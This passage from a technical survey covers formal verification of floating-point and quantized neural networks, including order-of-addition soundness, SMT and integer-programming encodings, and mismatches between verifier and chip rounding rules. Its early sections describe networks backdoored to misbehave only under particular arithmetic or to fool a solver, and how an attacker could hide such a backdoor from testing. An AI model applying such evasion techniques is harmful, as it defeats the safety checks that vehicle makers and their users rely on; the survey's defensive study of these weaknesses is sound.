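The precision result is more relevant to vehicles because a developer who verifies a float32 model in float64 and then deploys it in an 8-bit format changes the arithmetic far more than Szász and colleagues did. The work is also directly connected to the industry through Continental, the German automotive supplier. The paper's acknowledgements mention a university programme with the company, and Szász's slides summarizing the project carry Continental's copyright notice.

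None of the environments that the researchers tried triggered the hardest order case, so the order result is weaker than it first looks. A verifier that called this network safe was right about every environment in the experiment and wrong only about an order that some other system might use. Its answer is false if the environment allows any order, but nobody has shown that it is false if the environment includes only the orders that a given chip and compiler actually use.

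All the networks were built to fail, so the experiments don't show how often a change of order breaks a proof about a normally trained network. Murray's unsuccessful search for false certificates on ordinary images suggests that such cases are rare in float32. The backdoors are also easy to notice in the environment where they are active, because running a test set on the target chip would show an accuracy of 0.11%. An attacker could avoid this by making the backdoor require both a particular environment and a particular input pattern. Tests on the chip would then look normal, and an analysis of the wrong environment would miss the backdoor.

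Knowing the chip's order of operations does not by itself limit what a supplier can build, either. Park and colleagues prove that, for any fixed order, networks with most common activation functions can exactly represent every function from a given set of floating-point inputs to floating-point outputs. This result concerns what is possible in principle, and does not show that a single set of weights can behave well in one order and badly in another. Szász and colleagues showed that by constructing an example.

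### A bound that holds for every order

Szász and colleagues do not offer a practically sound verifier. The work that comes closest for ordinary float32 networks is Murray's certifier, which avoids the search for the worst order. It relies on a standard result in numerical analysis: however a program orders the additions, the error of a sum of n numbers is at most about

(n − 1) × u × (the sum of the numbers' absolute values)

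where u is 2⁻²⁴ in float32. For 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, the absolute values add up to slightly more than 2²⁵, so the bound is about 2 × 2⁻²⁴ × 2²⁵ = 4. The computed result must lie between about −3 and 5. This range is much wider than necessary, since the only possible results are 0 and 1, but it takes one short calculation and contains both. If a switch of this kind decides the class, a certifier that uses the bound cannot rule out either setting and refuses the certificate.

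Such a certifier can be practically sound without settling the NP-hardness conjecture, but it will reject some safe networks. Murray takes the order-independent bound from the textbook literature, but his machine-checked proofs assume that the additions run one after another. The bound also depends on the number format through u, so the format must still be known. It covers only rearrangements of the same products, so a proof for the ordinary sum does not extend to the Winograd method for convolutions, which calculates different products.

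Murray and Szász disagree on whether any existing neural network verifier is sound for floating point. Szász says none is, while Murray counts a few as sound, including ERAN and FMIPVerify. They disagree partly because their requirements differ. Murray's theory assumes that the chip rounds every operation separately and to the nearest number, whereas practical soundness in Szász's sense has to hold for whatever the deployed software does. Murray accepts that this gap matters and cites Szász and colleagues' point that a mismatch with the assumed arithmetic undermines any verifier.

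### What the verifier has to know about the environment

Szász and colleagues conclude that verification needs a deterministic and fully described environment. Both conditions are necessary. A chip that always adds in the same order is deterministic, but a verifier can still use the wrong order if the chip's order is not described. *CertiSum* (2026), which deals with reproducible training, makes the same point about software. Fixing the order makes the rounding error repeatable, but two implementations that fix different orders can produce different results.

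The formats that verifiers read are only beginning to carry this information. VNN-LIB is the standard language for stating the property that a verifier should prove about an ONNX network, but version 1.0 could not specify which number type to assume. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) add types such as float64 or int32 to the declaration of each network's inputs and outputs, though a declared type does not determine the order of additions. The new standard leaves the meaning of the network to a separate definition, which has to specify the exact function that each ONNX model computes. ONNX has no such formal definition yet, and the working group on its safety-related profile had announced no release date when Roy and colleagues wrote. Roy and colleagues also note that verification reports sometimes omit even the ONNX version.

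VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers, has had to choose an environment to decide which tool is right. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) explain in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that earlier editions accepted counterexamples that broke the stated constraints by a small tolerance, so one tool could prove a property, another could refute it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample's input had to satisfy the constraints exactly, and the organizers ran it on a CPU with fixed versions of Python, ONNX and ONNX Runtime. If the output violated the property without any tolerance, the counterexample counted against any tool that claimed a proof. If the output fell short of a violation by no more than 10⁻⁴, the tool that submitted the input still received full points, but tools that claimed a proof lost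 none.

This rule makes the results reproducible, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that verdicts on borderline cases can still depend on the implementation, partly because of the order of evaluation. The rule also tests proofs only through counterexamples that other tools find, so it would not reject the proof of a network that fails only in an order the reference software never uses.

For a vehicle chip, the description of the order of additions would have to come from the compiler's maker or from measurement. *TAO* (2025) cites FPRev, a tool that works out the order of additions in a given combination of software and hardware. Each build would also need a new description, because a proof that depends on one order of additions applies only to builds that keep that order.

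Another solution is to make the order irrelevant. A Kulisch accumulator, which *Rethinking floating point for deep learning* (2018) describes, is a register wide enough to hold both the largest and the smallest possible product at full precision. The chip adds all the products in it without error and rounds once at the end, so every order gives the same result. Float32 products need a register of more than 550 bits, while products in E4M3, a common 8-bit floating-point format, need about 36 bits, plus some room for the sign and carries.

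The integer sums in an INT8 network do not depend on the order of operations, so a verifier has to model rounding only in requantization and similar steps. Any layers that the compiler leaves in floating point remain sensitive to the order.

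## How is an integer network verified directly?

Requantization is the hard step in verifying an 8-bit network. *How Many Bits Does it Take to Quantize Your Neural Network?* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and Lechner, 2020) introduced the first complete method for networks with several bits per number. Earlier exact methods covered only binarized networks, whose numbers have a single bit.

### From a ramp to a staircase

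A ReLU neuron in the idealized network has two linear pieces, and a verifier such as MIPVerify uses a 0-or-1 variable for each neuron to choose between them. Once it has fixed these variables, only linear constraints on real numbers remain, which solvers handle quickly.

Requantization turns the sloping piece into a staircase. In the neuron from the first section, the output stays the same for about 122 consecutive sums, then rises by one, and repeats this pattern until it reaches 127. Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić note in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (2020) that the number of flat pieces grows exponentially with the number of bits, which makes methods based on linear programming extremely inefficient.

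A verifier could replace the staircase with a band, because the rounded output, before clipping, is always within half a step of M × a, where a is the sum and M the rescaling factor. The band is sound but loose. Suppose a neuron in the next layer also has the weights 127 and −76 and the same M. Half a step of uncertainty in each input can move its output by up to 0.83 steps, and its own rounding can add up to another half step.

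Ignoring the staircase altogether is unsafe. *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks* (Mistry, Saha and Biswas, 2022) gives a tiny network whose output is always at least 2.09375 in floating point but can be 2.0625 with 4 fractional bits. Giacobbe and colleagues found that Reluplex, a verifier for idealized ReLU networks, reached false conclusions about quantized versions of a handwritten-digit classifier, and did so more often as the number of bits fell.

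### Writing the network as a bit-vector formula

Giacobbe and colleagues hand the problem to an SMT solver, a program that searches for values that make a logical formula true or proves that none exist. The variables are bit-vectors, strings of bits of a fixed length, and the formula can use the operations a processor has, such as multiplication, shifts and comparisons. It has three parts, joined by "and":

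- the input lies in the stated set;
- every neuron has the value that the integer arithmetic gives it;
- the output violates the property.

If the solver finds values that satisfy the formula, they contain a counterexample. If it proves that none exist, the property holds for every input in the set.

Each neuron takes three equations. The first computes the weighted sum of the inputs. The second shifts the sum right by F, the number of fractional bits, and adds the bias. The third clamps the result between 0 and the largest allowed value. A shift can only divide by a power of two, so this scheme does not cover every M. The neuron from the first section has an M of about 0.00819, and the nearest power of two is 1/128. Shifting its sum of 7,427 right by 7 bits gives 58, on a slightly different output scale, while the original scheme gives 61.

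The layout of the formula matters a great deal. A neuron with 784 inputs sums 784 products, and the obvious formula adds them one after another. Integers can be added in any order, so Giacobbe and colleagues add the products in pairs, then add the pair sums in pairs, and so on. This reduces the longest chain of additions from hundreds to about ten.

The method was tested on a classifier with 890 neurons, counting the 784 input pixels, quantized to between 6 and 10 bits. With the paired layout, the solver Boolector computed every attack within 16 hours, with a median of 3 hours 41 minutes. With the chain layout, it timed out on every case above 6 bits. Bit-vector formulas are still used for small networks. *Neural Model Checking* (2024) sped up its checks by separating the positive weights from the negative ones, so that the solver multiplies only non-negative numbers and subtracts once at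 the end.

### More bits do not always mean more robustness

Giacobbe and colleagues show that proving a 10-bit version of a network robust does not prove that the 8-bit version is robust, or the other way round. For example, rounding 5/16 gives 1/2 with one fractional bit, 1/4 with two and 3/8 with three, so the value falls and then rises as the precision increases. If the classifier's decision depends on whether this value exceeds 0.3, the two-bit version disagrees with the other two.

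In one example, a network with one input, four hidden neurons and two outputs can lose or gain robustness as fractional bits are added, although every weight is exact in all three formats. Around the input 3/2, the versions with one and three fractional bits are robust, but the version with two is not. Around the input 9/2, only the version with two fractional bits is robust. The three-bit version computes the same values there as the idealized network, so a proof or a counterexample for the idealized network can be wrong for the quantized one. Even when two versions are both vulnerable, an attack on one may fail on the other.

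A carmaker's proof applies to only one bit width, so the verifier has to run again if a supplier changes a layer from 16 to 8 bits, or back.

### What the PSPACE-hardness result covers

Finding a counterexample for an idealized ReLU network is NP-complete when linear inequalities describe the allowed inputs and outputs. Henzinger and colleagues prove that the problem is PSPACE-hard for quantized networks. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows polynomially with the problem's size. It contains NP, and most researchers believe it is larger.

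The theorem concerns a language for the output condition that compares whole bit-vectors for equality and combines them bit by bit with "and", "or" and "not". The network's description gives the width of each bit-vector as a binary number. The theorem holds without any condition on the inputs.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula that mixes "for all" and "there exists" is true, a standard PSPACE-complete problem. If a formula has k "for all" variables, they have 2^k combinations of values. The proof builds a network whose neurons are 2^k bits wide, one bit for each combination, so a single bitwise comparison checks all the combinations at once. The network's description stays short because writing the number 2^k takes only k + 1 binary digits.

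No chip has such neurons. If every value has 8 bits, a counterexample is a list of 8-bit inputs that anyone can check by running the network once, so the search for one is in NP, as it is for idealized networks. Henzinger and colleagues caution that their specification language is more expressive than the linear inequalities that most specifications use. Robustness needs only such inequalities. They still give the theorem as part of the reason tools for quantized networks lag behind. The theorem doesn't establish this, because it leaves open whether proving the robustness of 8-bit networks is harder in principle than proving it for idealized ones.

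### Shrinking the formula

The same paper's practical improvements matter more for 8-bit networks. Before calling the solver, Henzinger and colleagues use interval analysis to find the range of each neuron over the input set. If the two inputs of the neuron from the first section, 89 and 51, can each change by up to 2, the sum is smallest for inputs of 87 and 53 and largest for 91 and 49, so it lies between 7,021 and 7,833.

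The ranges show that the sum is always positive and never large enough to clip, so the solver does not need the branches for 0 and for the maximum. They also show that the sum fits into 14 bits, whereas a general rule for two products of 8-bit numbers reserves 18. The formula can also reuse multiplications. If it already contains 3 × x, shifting that result one bit to the left gives 6 × x.

They tested these improvements on 6-bit networks for MNIST and Fashion MNIST, with changes of 1 to 4 brightness levels per pixel. The paper gives the layers as 784, 64, 32 and 10 neurons, though a later paper that reused the published networks lists only one hidden layer, with 64 neurons. The new method settled 318 of 391 MNIST cases, compared with 115 for the earlier encoding with the same underlying solver. The median time on solved cases fell from 2,798 seconds to 5. On Fashion MNIST it settled 194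 of 264 cases, compared with 52.

Nearly all of the gain came from the ranges and the removed branches. The method settled 107 MNIST cases without the ranges and 88 without the branch removal. Disabling either of the other two techniques reduced the total by at most three.

### Integer linear programming

An integer linear program is a set of linear constraints on variables that must be whole numbers. Solvers such as Gurobi first drop the whole-number requirement, solve the easier problem, and then split it into cases wherever a variable comes out fractional. Rounding to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, is

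y = floor(M × a + 1/2)

and two linear constraints express it exactly when y is a whole number:

y ≤ M × a + 1/2 < y + 1

For the neuron from the first section, a is 7,427 and M × a + 1/2 is about 61.32. Only 61 satisfies the constraints, because 60 fails the second (61.32 is not less than 61) and 62 fails the first.

Clipping needs a 0-or-1 variable b and a constant B larger than any value in the network. If r is the rounded value, then y = min(r, 127) becomes

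y ≤ r, y ≤ 127, y ≥ r − B × b, y ≥ 127 − B × (1 − b)

The third constraint requires y to be at least r when b = 0, and the fourth requires y to be at least 127 when b = 1. For r = 61, b = 1 is impossible because y would have to be at least 127 and at most 61, so the solver sets b to 0 and y to 61. When the inputs are 1.0 and 0, the sum of 16,129 gives r = 132 after rounding, which makes b = 0 impossible, so y is 127. The lower limit works the same way, and because ReLU also sets a lower limit, one clipping step can apply both.

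Mistry and colleagues use constraints of this kind for chips that round down instead of to the nearest integer. *QVIP* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) instead uses one 0-or-1 variable for each value the neuron can output. Exactly one of these variables equals 1, and it fixes both the output and the range in which M × a must lie. An 8-bit neuron with outputs from 0 to 127 needs 128 variables, but with the input ranges above, the output can only lie between 57 and 64, so eight are enough. This encoding works for any step function, so in principle it would also work for the lookup tables that D-Robotics specifies for functions such as the arccosine.

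*Towards Efficient Verification of Quantized Neural Networks* (Huang, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extends integer programming to the scheme PyTorch uses, in which M can be any positive number and zero points need not be 0. It also fuses batch normalization into the preceding layer, as a compiler does, and so verifies the fused weights.

In QVIP's tests on the MNIST network that Henzinger and colleagues had used, integer programming solved all 97 cases at a radius of 4 brightness levels, while the SMT method solved 54.6%. On the cases both could solve, the SMT method took 4,800 seconds in total and QVIP took about 11 on a single thread. Mistry and colleagues also report a lower mean time than the improved SMT method on MNIST, 5.5 seconds against 90, in a set-up they call slightly different. Their median of 5.4 seconds is no better than the SMT method's 5, so the gain came from the hard cases.

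Integer programming does not always outperform SMT solving. Mistry and colleagues also tested their tool on 45 networks for aircraft collision avoidance, each with six hidden layers of 50 neurons. Of 180 properties, their tool timed out on 40 with one thread and 20 with eight, while the SMT solver timed out on 5.

### Bounds and gradients before the solver

Most of the solving time goes into determining which case applies to each neuron, so fast methods that settle some cases in advance speed up verification considerably. Huang and colleagues run two such methods before they call Gurobi. The first uses Marabou, an existing verifier for ReLU networks, to bound every neuron. They treat rounding as the half-step band and rewrite clipping as two ReLU functions, which Marabou supports. The bounds sometimes prove the property on their own, and otherwise they narrow the ranges in the integer program.

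The other method looks for a counterexample by following gradients, which show how to change each pixel to reduce the margin. Rounding blocks this, because a staircase has a slope of 0 everywhere except at its jumps. The researchers replace Round(x) by

Round(x) + x − x

and instruct the software to treat the last x as a constant when it computes slopes. The value is still the rounded one, but the slope is now 1, so the search receives a usable direction through every layer.

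The tests used 100 MNIST images with a limit of 300 seconds each. For a network with two hidden layers of 512 neurons and a radius of 4, integer programming alone timed out on 97 images. Adding bounds reduced that to 16, and adding the gradient search resolved only one more. For a network with two hidden layers of 256 neurons and a radius of 16, 99 images timed out with or without bounds, but the gradient search reduced that to 50. Robustness is easier to prove at small radii, and counterexamples are easier to find at large ones. Zhang and colleagues also found that the hardest cases lie near the largest radius at which the network is still robust.

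### The solver's own arithmetic

These encodings are sound and complete in theory, but Gurobi calculates in float64 and accepts slightly inexact answers. Mistry and colleagues let it accept a value as an integer if it is within 10⁻⁹ of one. The backdoor of Zombori and colleagues made the same solver return a wrong answer. An integer network is harder to exploit this way because its weights are small and float64 represents every 32-bit total exactly. The large constant B and the strict inequality remain weak points.

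Gurobi has no strict inequality, so the tools replace M × a + 1/2 < y + 1 by

M × a + 1/2 ≤ y + 1 − ε

with a small constant ε. In the example, M is exactly 26/3175, so M × a + 1/2 is always a multiple of 1/6350, and any ε up to that size is correct. If ε is larger, the constraints exclude some sums that the chip can produce. The solver may then find no solution at all, and the tool reports a proof. Setting ε to 0 is safe. When M × a + 1/2 is exactly 62, the constraints then allow both 61 and 62, so the tool may report a counterexample that does not exist but never a false proof.

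ε is harder to choose for the arithmetic that chips use. With a 32-bit multiplier, M in this example becomes a whole number divided by 2³⁷, so the largest correct ε is about 7 × 10⁻¹², far below the integer programming solver's tolerance. An SMT solver for bit-vectors avoids this problem because it works directly on the bits. Users of integer programming can confirm any counterexample by running the integer network on it, but they can't check a proof this way.

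The tools also model different arithmetic, and their descriptions are sometimes inconsistent. Giacobbe and colleagues describe rounding toward zero but encode a right shift, which rounds down, so −2.5 becomes −3 instead of −2. The worked examples of Mistry and colleagues clip at −256 and 255, the range of a 9-bit number, although their general formula gives the correct 8-bit range. Any of these rules may also differ from the arithmetic on a particular chip.

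### Training networks that are easier to verify

The difficulty of a proof also depends on how the network was trained. Zhang and colleagues used quantization-aware training to produce networks with one hidden layer of 100 neurons at several bit widths. The 6-bit and 8-bit versions had almost the same accuracy, 97.58% and 97.45%. At a radius of 10, QVIP settled 27.6% of the cases for the 6-bit network within two hours each, and all of the cases for the 8-bit network in 0.8 seconds on average.

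The likely reason is that the 8-bit network was more robust, so a radius of 10 was further from its limit. Zhang and colleagues found more robust images at higher bit widths throughout these experiments. Their finding does not contradict that of Giacobbe and colleagues, who quantized a network after training, when its weights could no longer adapt to the rounding. More bits may not help in general, because the experiments covered only a few small networks.

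Huang and colleagues ran QVIP on a network of the same shape with different weights, and it timed out on 30 of 100 images at a radius of 4 and on all 100 at a radius of 8. They present this comparison only for reference. Their time limit was shorter, but that cannot explain the difference, because the 8-bit network in the QVIP paper took about 0.3 seconds per case at a radius of 4. The different weights probably explain much of the gap, so the times reported in this literature depend as much on the test networks as on the tools.

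Training can also make a network easier to verify. *Quantization-aware Interval Bound Propagation for Training Certifiably Robust Quantized Neural Networks* (2022) applies interval analysis to the quantized network during training. The method computes the range of every neuron over a set of changed inputs and derives the lowest margin those ranges allow. It then adjusts the weights to raise that margin as well as the margin for the unchanged image. In the example neuron, changing the inputs by up to 2 spreads the output from 57 to 64, and smaller weights would narrow this range. A network trained this way tends to keep its ranges narrow, so a fast analysis can prove robustness where an ordinary network would need the solver. The training usually reduces accuracy somewhat on unchanged images.

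### How large the verified networks are

The table lists the largest fully connected image classifier that each group reported, except for QVIP, where it lists the 100-neuron network. Layer sizes are in order from the 784 input pixels to the 10 output classes.

| Work | Network | Bits | Rounding after the sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe and colleagues, 2020 | 890 neurons | 6 to 10 | right shift | all attacks computed within 16 hours |
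| Henzinger and colleagues, 2020 | 784-64-32-10 | 6 | right shift, down | 318 of 391 cases, radius 1 to 4 |
| Zhang and colleagues, 2022 | 784-100-10 | 6 | power of two, nearest | 87 of 99 cases within 2 hours, radius 4 |
| Mistry and colleagues, 2022 | 784-256-256-10 | 8 | right shift, down | 100 of 100 cases within 1 hour |
| Huang and colleagues, 2023 | 784-512-512-10 | 8 | any scale, nearest | 89 of 100 cases within 30 minutes, radius 4 |

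All of these methods start from inputs that are already integers, and the format of those integers affects how hard the problem is. Mistry and colleagues also quantized a VNN-COMP 2021 network with the same layer sizes as their own largest network, and settled all 15 cases for changes of up to 0.05 per pixel. Their inputs had only 5 fractional bits, so each pixel could take four or five values within that distance, compared with about 25 for an ordinary 8-bit pixel.

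The radii tested are also small. A radius of 4 brightness levels is about 0.016 on a scale from 0 to 1, while Jia and Rinard allowed a radius of 0.1 for MNIST. When Huang and colleagues doubled the radius to 8, their tool settled only 18 of the 100 cases for the largest network.

These measurements date from 2020 to 2023, and solvers have improved since. Faster computers alone would probably not improve the results much. Huang and colleagues gave their solver 20 threads and gained less than 10%, and raising the time limit from 5 to 30 minutes settled only a few more cases.

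The integer networks verified so far are much smaller than a vehicle's perception network. Huang's largest network needs about 670,000 multiplications per image. Henzinger and colleagues estimate that an image classifier needs more than a billion operations, roughly a thousand times as many. A two-megapixel color camera also delivers about six million values per frame instead of 784. Zhang and colleagues say that networks of that scale may require approximations, which would make verification incomplete.

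Exact integer verification is closer to practical use for small networks that take a few measurements as input instead of an image. Mistry and colleagues tested a network that predicts whether two vehicles will collide, which has 40 neurons in its first layer followed by 19 ReLU neurons. Their tool proved or disproved all 500 properties, in under 3 seconds on average.

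## Do the verifiers' integer rules match those of the chip?

An exact verifier for integer networks proves facts about the arithmetic its designers wrote into the formula, which may differ from the rules the chip's maker chose. If the two differ in even one rounding step, the proof is not bit-exact for the chip.

Suppose a network divides its final sums by 128, and the sums are 320 for the correct class and 256 for a competing class. The rescaled scores are 2.5 and 2. If the code rounds halves up, the correct class wins 3 to 2. If it rounds halves to the nearest even number, both classes score 2, and the code usually picks the one listed first. A verifier that rounds halves up can therefore prove an image robust even though a chip that rounds halves to even assigns it to the wrong class.

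### What the specifications fix

Huang and colleagues present their tool as the first formal method to capture precisely the quantization scheme of PyTorch and TensorFlow. Its constraints round 2.5 to 3. However, when either framework exports a network to ONNX, each simulated rounding step becomes a pair of standard operators. One of them, *QuantizeLinear*, does the rounding and sends halves to the nearest even number, so 2.5 becomes 2.

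ONNX also has operators that compute a whole layer in integers, but some are defined more fully than others. *QLinearMatMul*, for matrix products, rounds halves to even, clips the result and allows overflow only in a 32-bit sum. *QLinearConv*, for convolutions, specifies the scales and a 32-bit bias but not how to handle rounding or overflow. Google also does not specify how its on-device scheme rounds ties.

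NVIDIA's *Working with Quantized Types*, from the TensorRT documentation, specifies that halves round to the nearest even integer when floating-point values are converted to INT8. The rule does not cover how a fused kernel converts its integer sum to an 8-bit output, and NVIDIA does not publish the kernels' source code.

| Arithmetic | Rounding | 2.5 becomes | Weight scales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Giacobbe, Henzinger, Mistry and their colleagues | drops the fraction | 2 | powers of two |
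| Huang and colleagues | nearest, halves up | 3 | any, one per neuron |
| ONNX, matrix product | nearest, halves to even | 2 | any, one per matrix or per column |
| ONNX, convolution | not stated | unknown | any, one per layer or per output channel |
| Google, convolution | not stated | unknown | any, one per output channel |
| NVIDIA, conversion to INT8 | nearest, halves to even | 2 | any, one per tensor, channel or block |

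Changing the tie rule in Huang's equations would not be enough to match ONNX, because the equations add the output's zero point before rounding, while ONNX adds it afterwards. The order makes no difference if halves round up, but it can if they round to even. For example, with a value of 2.5 and a zero point of 1, rounding first gives 2 + 1 = 3, but adding first gives 3.5, which rounds to 4.

Zero points differ between makers as well. NVIDIA's scheme has none, so the output of a ReLU neuron can use only the 128 codes from 0 to 127. Google's scheme can use all 256 codes for the same output. If a verifier assumes the wrong scheme, it analyzes a network with a different step size, even if it reads the right weights.

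### The scale matters more often than the tie

How often a tie occurs depends on the rescaling factor M. With M = 1/128, one sum in 128 is a tie, and the two tie rules give different answers for one sum in 256. Dropping the fraction, as three of the verifiers do, gives a lower answer than rounding to nearest for half of all sums. The neuron from the first section never produces a tie, because its M is 26/3175 and 3175 is odd.

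The tie rule therefore matters most on chips that use power-of-two scales, an option in some vehicle toolchains. *TDA4VM*, a thread on Texas Instruments' support forum, quotes the help text of the company's import tool, which lists four quantization styles, including "Fixed", the default, and "Power-of-2 Dynamic". A verifier has to match the style the engineer selected.

For other scales, the width of the multiplier matters more. A 32-bit multiplier represents 26/3175 almost exactly, but the closest 8-bit version, 67/8192, is 0.13% too small. With the exact factor, the 123 sums from 7,388 to 7,510 all round to 61. With the 8-bit multiplier, the lowest 10 of them round to 60. The error grows with the output, so near the top of the range it changes about one result in six. According to a comment in *Source code for afe.tvm_converter.quantization*, part of the chip maker SiMa's compiler, converting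 the network's scales to the chip's own parameters loses some precision through rounding.

The order of multiplication and rounding can also matter. NVIDIA multiplies by the reciprocal of the scale, while the ONNX formula divides by the scale. For example, 27/6 is exactly 4.5, which rounds to 4 under halves-to-even. To three significant digits, the reciprocal of 6 is 0.167, and 27 × 0.167 = 4.51, which rounds to 5. The same thing happens in float32, with much smaller errors. Some kernels round twice, once after the multiplication and again after the shift, which can turn 2.46 into 2.5 and then, if halves round up, into 3.

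All these cases assume that M is a constant. According to NVIDIA's *Quantization Schemes*, layer outputs in the 4-bit NVFP4 format require dynamic quantization, in which the chip computes a scale for each block of 16 values while the network runs. M then changes with the image, and none of the integer encodings in the previous section covers a changing M.

### Biases and overflow

Google and ONNX add the bias to the 32-bit sum before rescaling, whereas Huang and colleagues add it afterwards. If their bias is a whole number of output steps, the two methods can give different outputs. In the example neuron, a bias of 70 in units of the sum equals 0.57 output steps. Adding it before rescaling gives a sum of 7,497 and an output of 61. Rounding it to one step and adding it after rescaling gives an output of 62.

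The width of the bias also varies. Texas Instruments' library for the TDA4VM has used 16-bit biases for 8-bit networks. At the example neuron's scale, the largest bias that 16 bits can represent is about 1.06, compared with about 69,000 for 32 bits.

An integer sum can depend on the order of addition if an intermediate result overflows. ONNX Runtime's *x86/64 U8S8 Gemm Precision Fix* describes one such case. On many desktop processors, the fastest instructions for multiplying unsigned inputs by signed weights add neighboring products in 16 bits and clip the result at 32,767. Suppose four inputs are all 255 and their weights are 127, 127, −127 and 0. The true sum is 32,385. The first pair should give 64,770 but clips to 32,767, and adding the second pair, −32,385, leaves 382. Swapping the second and third weights would give the correct result. The developers added a slower, safe alternative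 but left it off by default.

Verifiers give the sum as many bits as it needs, so they don't model overflow or clipping. Their proofs therefore hold for a chip with wide enough accumulators but may not hold for one that clips partial sums. A desktop run is not a safe reference for the chip either if the desktop uses fast instructions that can clip partial sums.

How the arithmetic handles overflow matters as much as whether overflow occurs. An example in ONNX's documentation of the matrix product shows this, apparently by accident. It converts unsigned weights to signed ones by subtracting 127, which turns 255 into 128. The largest int8 value is 127, and NumPy wraps 128 around to −128. The documented output for that column is −9, but with clipping instead of wrapping, the output would be 127.

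### Layers that are not 8-bit

A network that its developers call INT8 usually contains other formats. In TensorRT's older, now deprecated mode, the builder runs a layer in INT8 only if that is faster than floating point. It also tends to keep the last convolution in float32 to reduce noise. In the newer mode, the model file marks every conversion between formats and the builder has to follow those marks, so a verifier can at least determine from the file which layers are integer.

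The format of the last layer determines whether the two classes can tie. Horizon's *Deployment Consistency Analysis* explains that a high-precision last layer returns 32-bit integers on two variants of the Journey 6 chip, the J6E and J6M, and float32 on the J6B, J6H and J6P. Neither format reduces the scores to 8 bits, so the sums of 320 and 256 would reach the software unrounded and the correct class would win. Ties in earlier layers still matter, because a difference of one step, multiplied by a weight of 127 and the example's M, moves a neuron in the next layer by 1.04 steps.

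The verifier's input can also differ from the chip's. Cameras often deliver images in NV12, a format that stores brightness for each pixel and color once for each block of four pixels. Horizon's compiler builds the conversion to the training format and the normalization of pixel values into the integer model. A proof about small changes to RGB pixels therefore does not directly cover small changes to the bytes that the chip receives.

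### Simulated quantization and integer execution

Training frameworks usually simulate quantization by rounding each value to the nearest step and converting it back to float32, so the weight −0.31 in the example neuron becomes −76 × 0.52/127, or about −0.3112. They then multiply and add these values in float32 and round the output to the nearest output step. The chip multiplies the integers 127 and −76 by the inputs and rescales the result with a multiplier and a shift. For the inputs in the first section, both methods give 61.

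The verifiers' integer rules and the chip's disagree when floating-point rounding pushes a value across a boundary between quantization steps, or when the chip uses an approximation, such as an 8-bit multiplier or a lookup table, for something the float32 simulation computes almost exactly. The simulation of a sum is exact when scales are powers of two and sums stay below 2²⁴, because float32 can then represent every intermediate value. Sums always stay below 2²⁴ for a neuron with up to 1,032 inputs if its zero points are 0.

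Horizon's toolchain saves the model at each stage, so the stages can be compared. It starts with the simulated model, converts the lookup-table operators to integer form, then converts the whole model, and finally produces the file that runs on the chip. Horizon expects quantization itself to reduce accuracy and warns that the two integer conversions can add further error. The last step should not change the results of integer operators. If the model contains fp16 or fp32 operators, though, Horizon says the results cannot match bit for bit, because desktop and Arm processors may order the calculations differently. For a purely integer model on this chip, the fully integer file is therefore the one to verify. Horizon's guide does not give the rounding rules for that file's operators, so a verifier would still need to get them from Horizon.

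Neither Horizon nor NVIDIA reports how often the simulated network and the integer one disagree. NVIDIA says that TensorRT's results will be very close to the framework's but not bitwise identical. UL, which sells a benchmark for inference engines, reports that output quality varies between engines running integer models. It attributes this to their different quantization methods, which include calibration, so its comparison would not isolate the integer arithmetic. The 10 sums in 123 calculated above are only an example for one neuron, and most such differences disappear in later layers.

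Horizon's comparison tool reports cosine similarity between the stages, which is useful for finding large errors but barely changes with small ones. If a layer has 1,000 outputs of about 50 and one of them changes by one step, the similarity is still about 0.9999998.

### Proofs that cover several rules

A verifier doesn't always need the chip's exact rule. Setting the small constant ε to 0 in Huang and colleagues' integer program lets a tie round either way, so a proof holds for both tie rules, whether the chip adds the zero point before or after rounding. Widening the limits in the same constraints can also cover an inexact multiplier. In the example neuron, the 8-bit multiplier shifts the result by at most 0.16 steps, so widening each limit by that much is enough.

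The verifier is then sound for a family of chips but no longer complete for any one of them. Widening the limits enough to include chips that drop the fraction makes the verifier even less precise, because about half of all sums then have two possible outputs.

### Emulators and exhaustive tests

Instead of publishing its kernels, a chipmaker can supply a program that reproduces their behavior. *hbdk-model-verifier, hbdk-sim, hbdk-hbm-attach Tool Usage Tutorial*, on the forum of the robotics company D-Robotics, describes such a program for the BPU, the accelerator in Horizon's chips. The program runs the compiled model on an ordinary desktop processor, and the tool can compare its results with those of a connected board, generating an input if the user supplies none.

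An emulator lets a verifier's designers check their formula against the chip's arithmetic without the chip, but the only evidence that the emulator matches the chip comes from the maker's claims and test frames. Horizon's tools compare the compiled file only at the final output, so they miss a rounding difference inside the network if it doesn't change the output for any tested frame.

Single operators are small enough to test completely. A lookup table for 8-bit inputs has 256 cases, and an addition of two 8-bit values has 65,536. A neuron with 1,000 inputs has far too many input combinations to test, but its rescaling step depends only on the weighted sum, which can take about 32.5 million values if the zero points are 0. Testers can produce every one of these sums on a closed chip by varying the bias. A test layer with a weight of 1, all 256 input values and 4,096 output channels whose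 biases are 256 apart covers about a million sums, so 32 such layers are enough.

The result applies to only one value of M and one kernel. A network with per-channel scales can have thousands of values of M, and the compiler may choose a different kernel for the test layer than for the real one. The method also assumes that the chip adds the products without clipping partial sums, which needs a separate test. Tests with a tolerance, like those that Google offers hardware makers, can't replace this method, because both 2 and 3 pass as the rounded value of 2.5 when the tolerance is one step.

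### Operators with a full specification

A working group is drafting the safety-related ONNX profile, called SONNX. In *SONNX*, a talk at the DATE 2026 conference, Jenn said the goal is to give each model a precise, unambiguous meaning without diverging from the ONNX standard. For quantized operators, the profile would have to fill gaps such as the missing rounding rule for convolutions.

*Verified Tensor Operators for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), an offshoot of the project, shows what a full specification can look like. It describes each operator in prose, mathematics and examples, then defines it formally in Why3, a platform for proving programs correct. A second, more concrete version works on C data structures, and its developers prove that it implements the mathematical definition. Why3 then generates C code from this version. The documentation lists addition, sigmoid, convolution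 and matrix multiplication among the operators but mentions no quantized ones. Its only complete network is a logistic regression.

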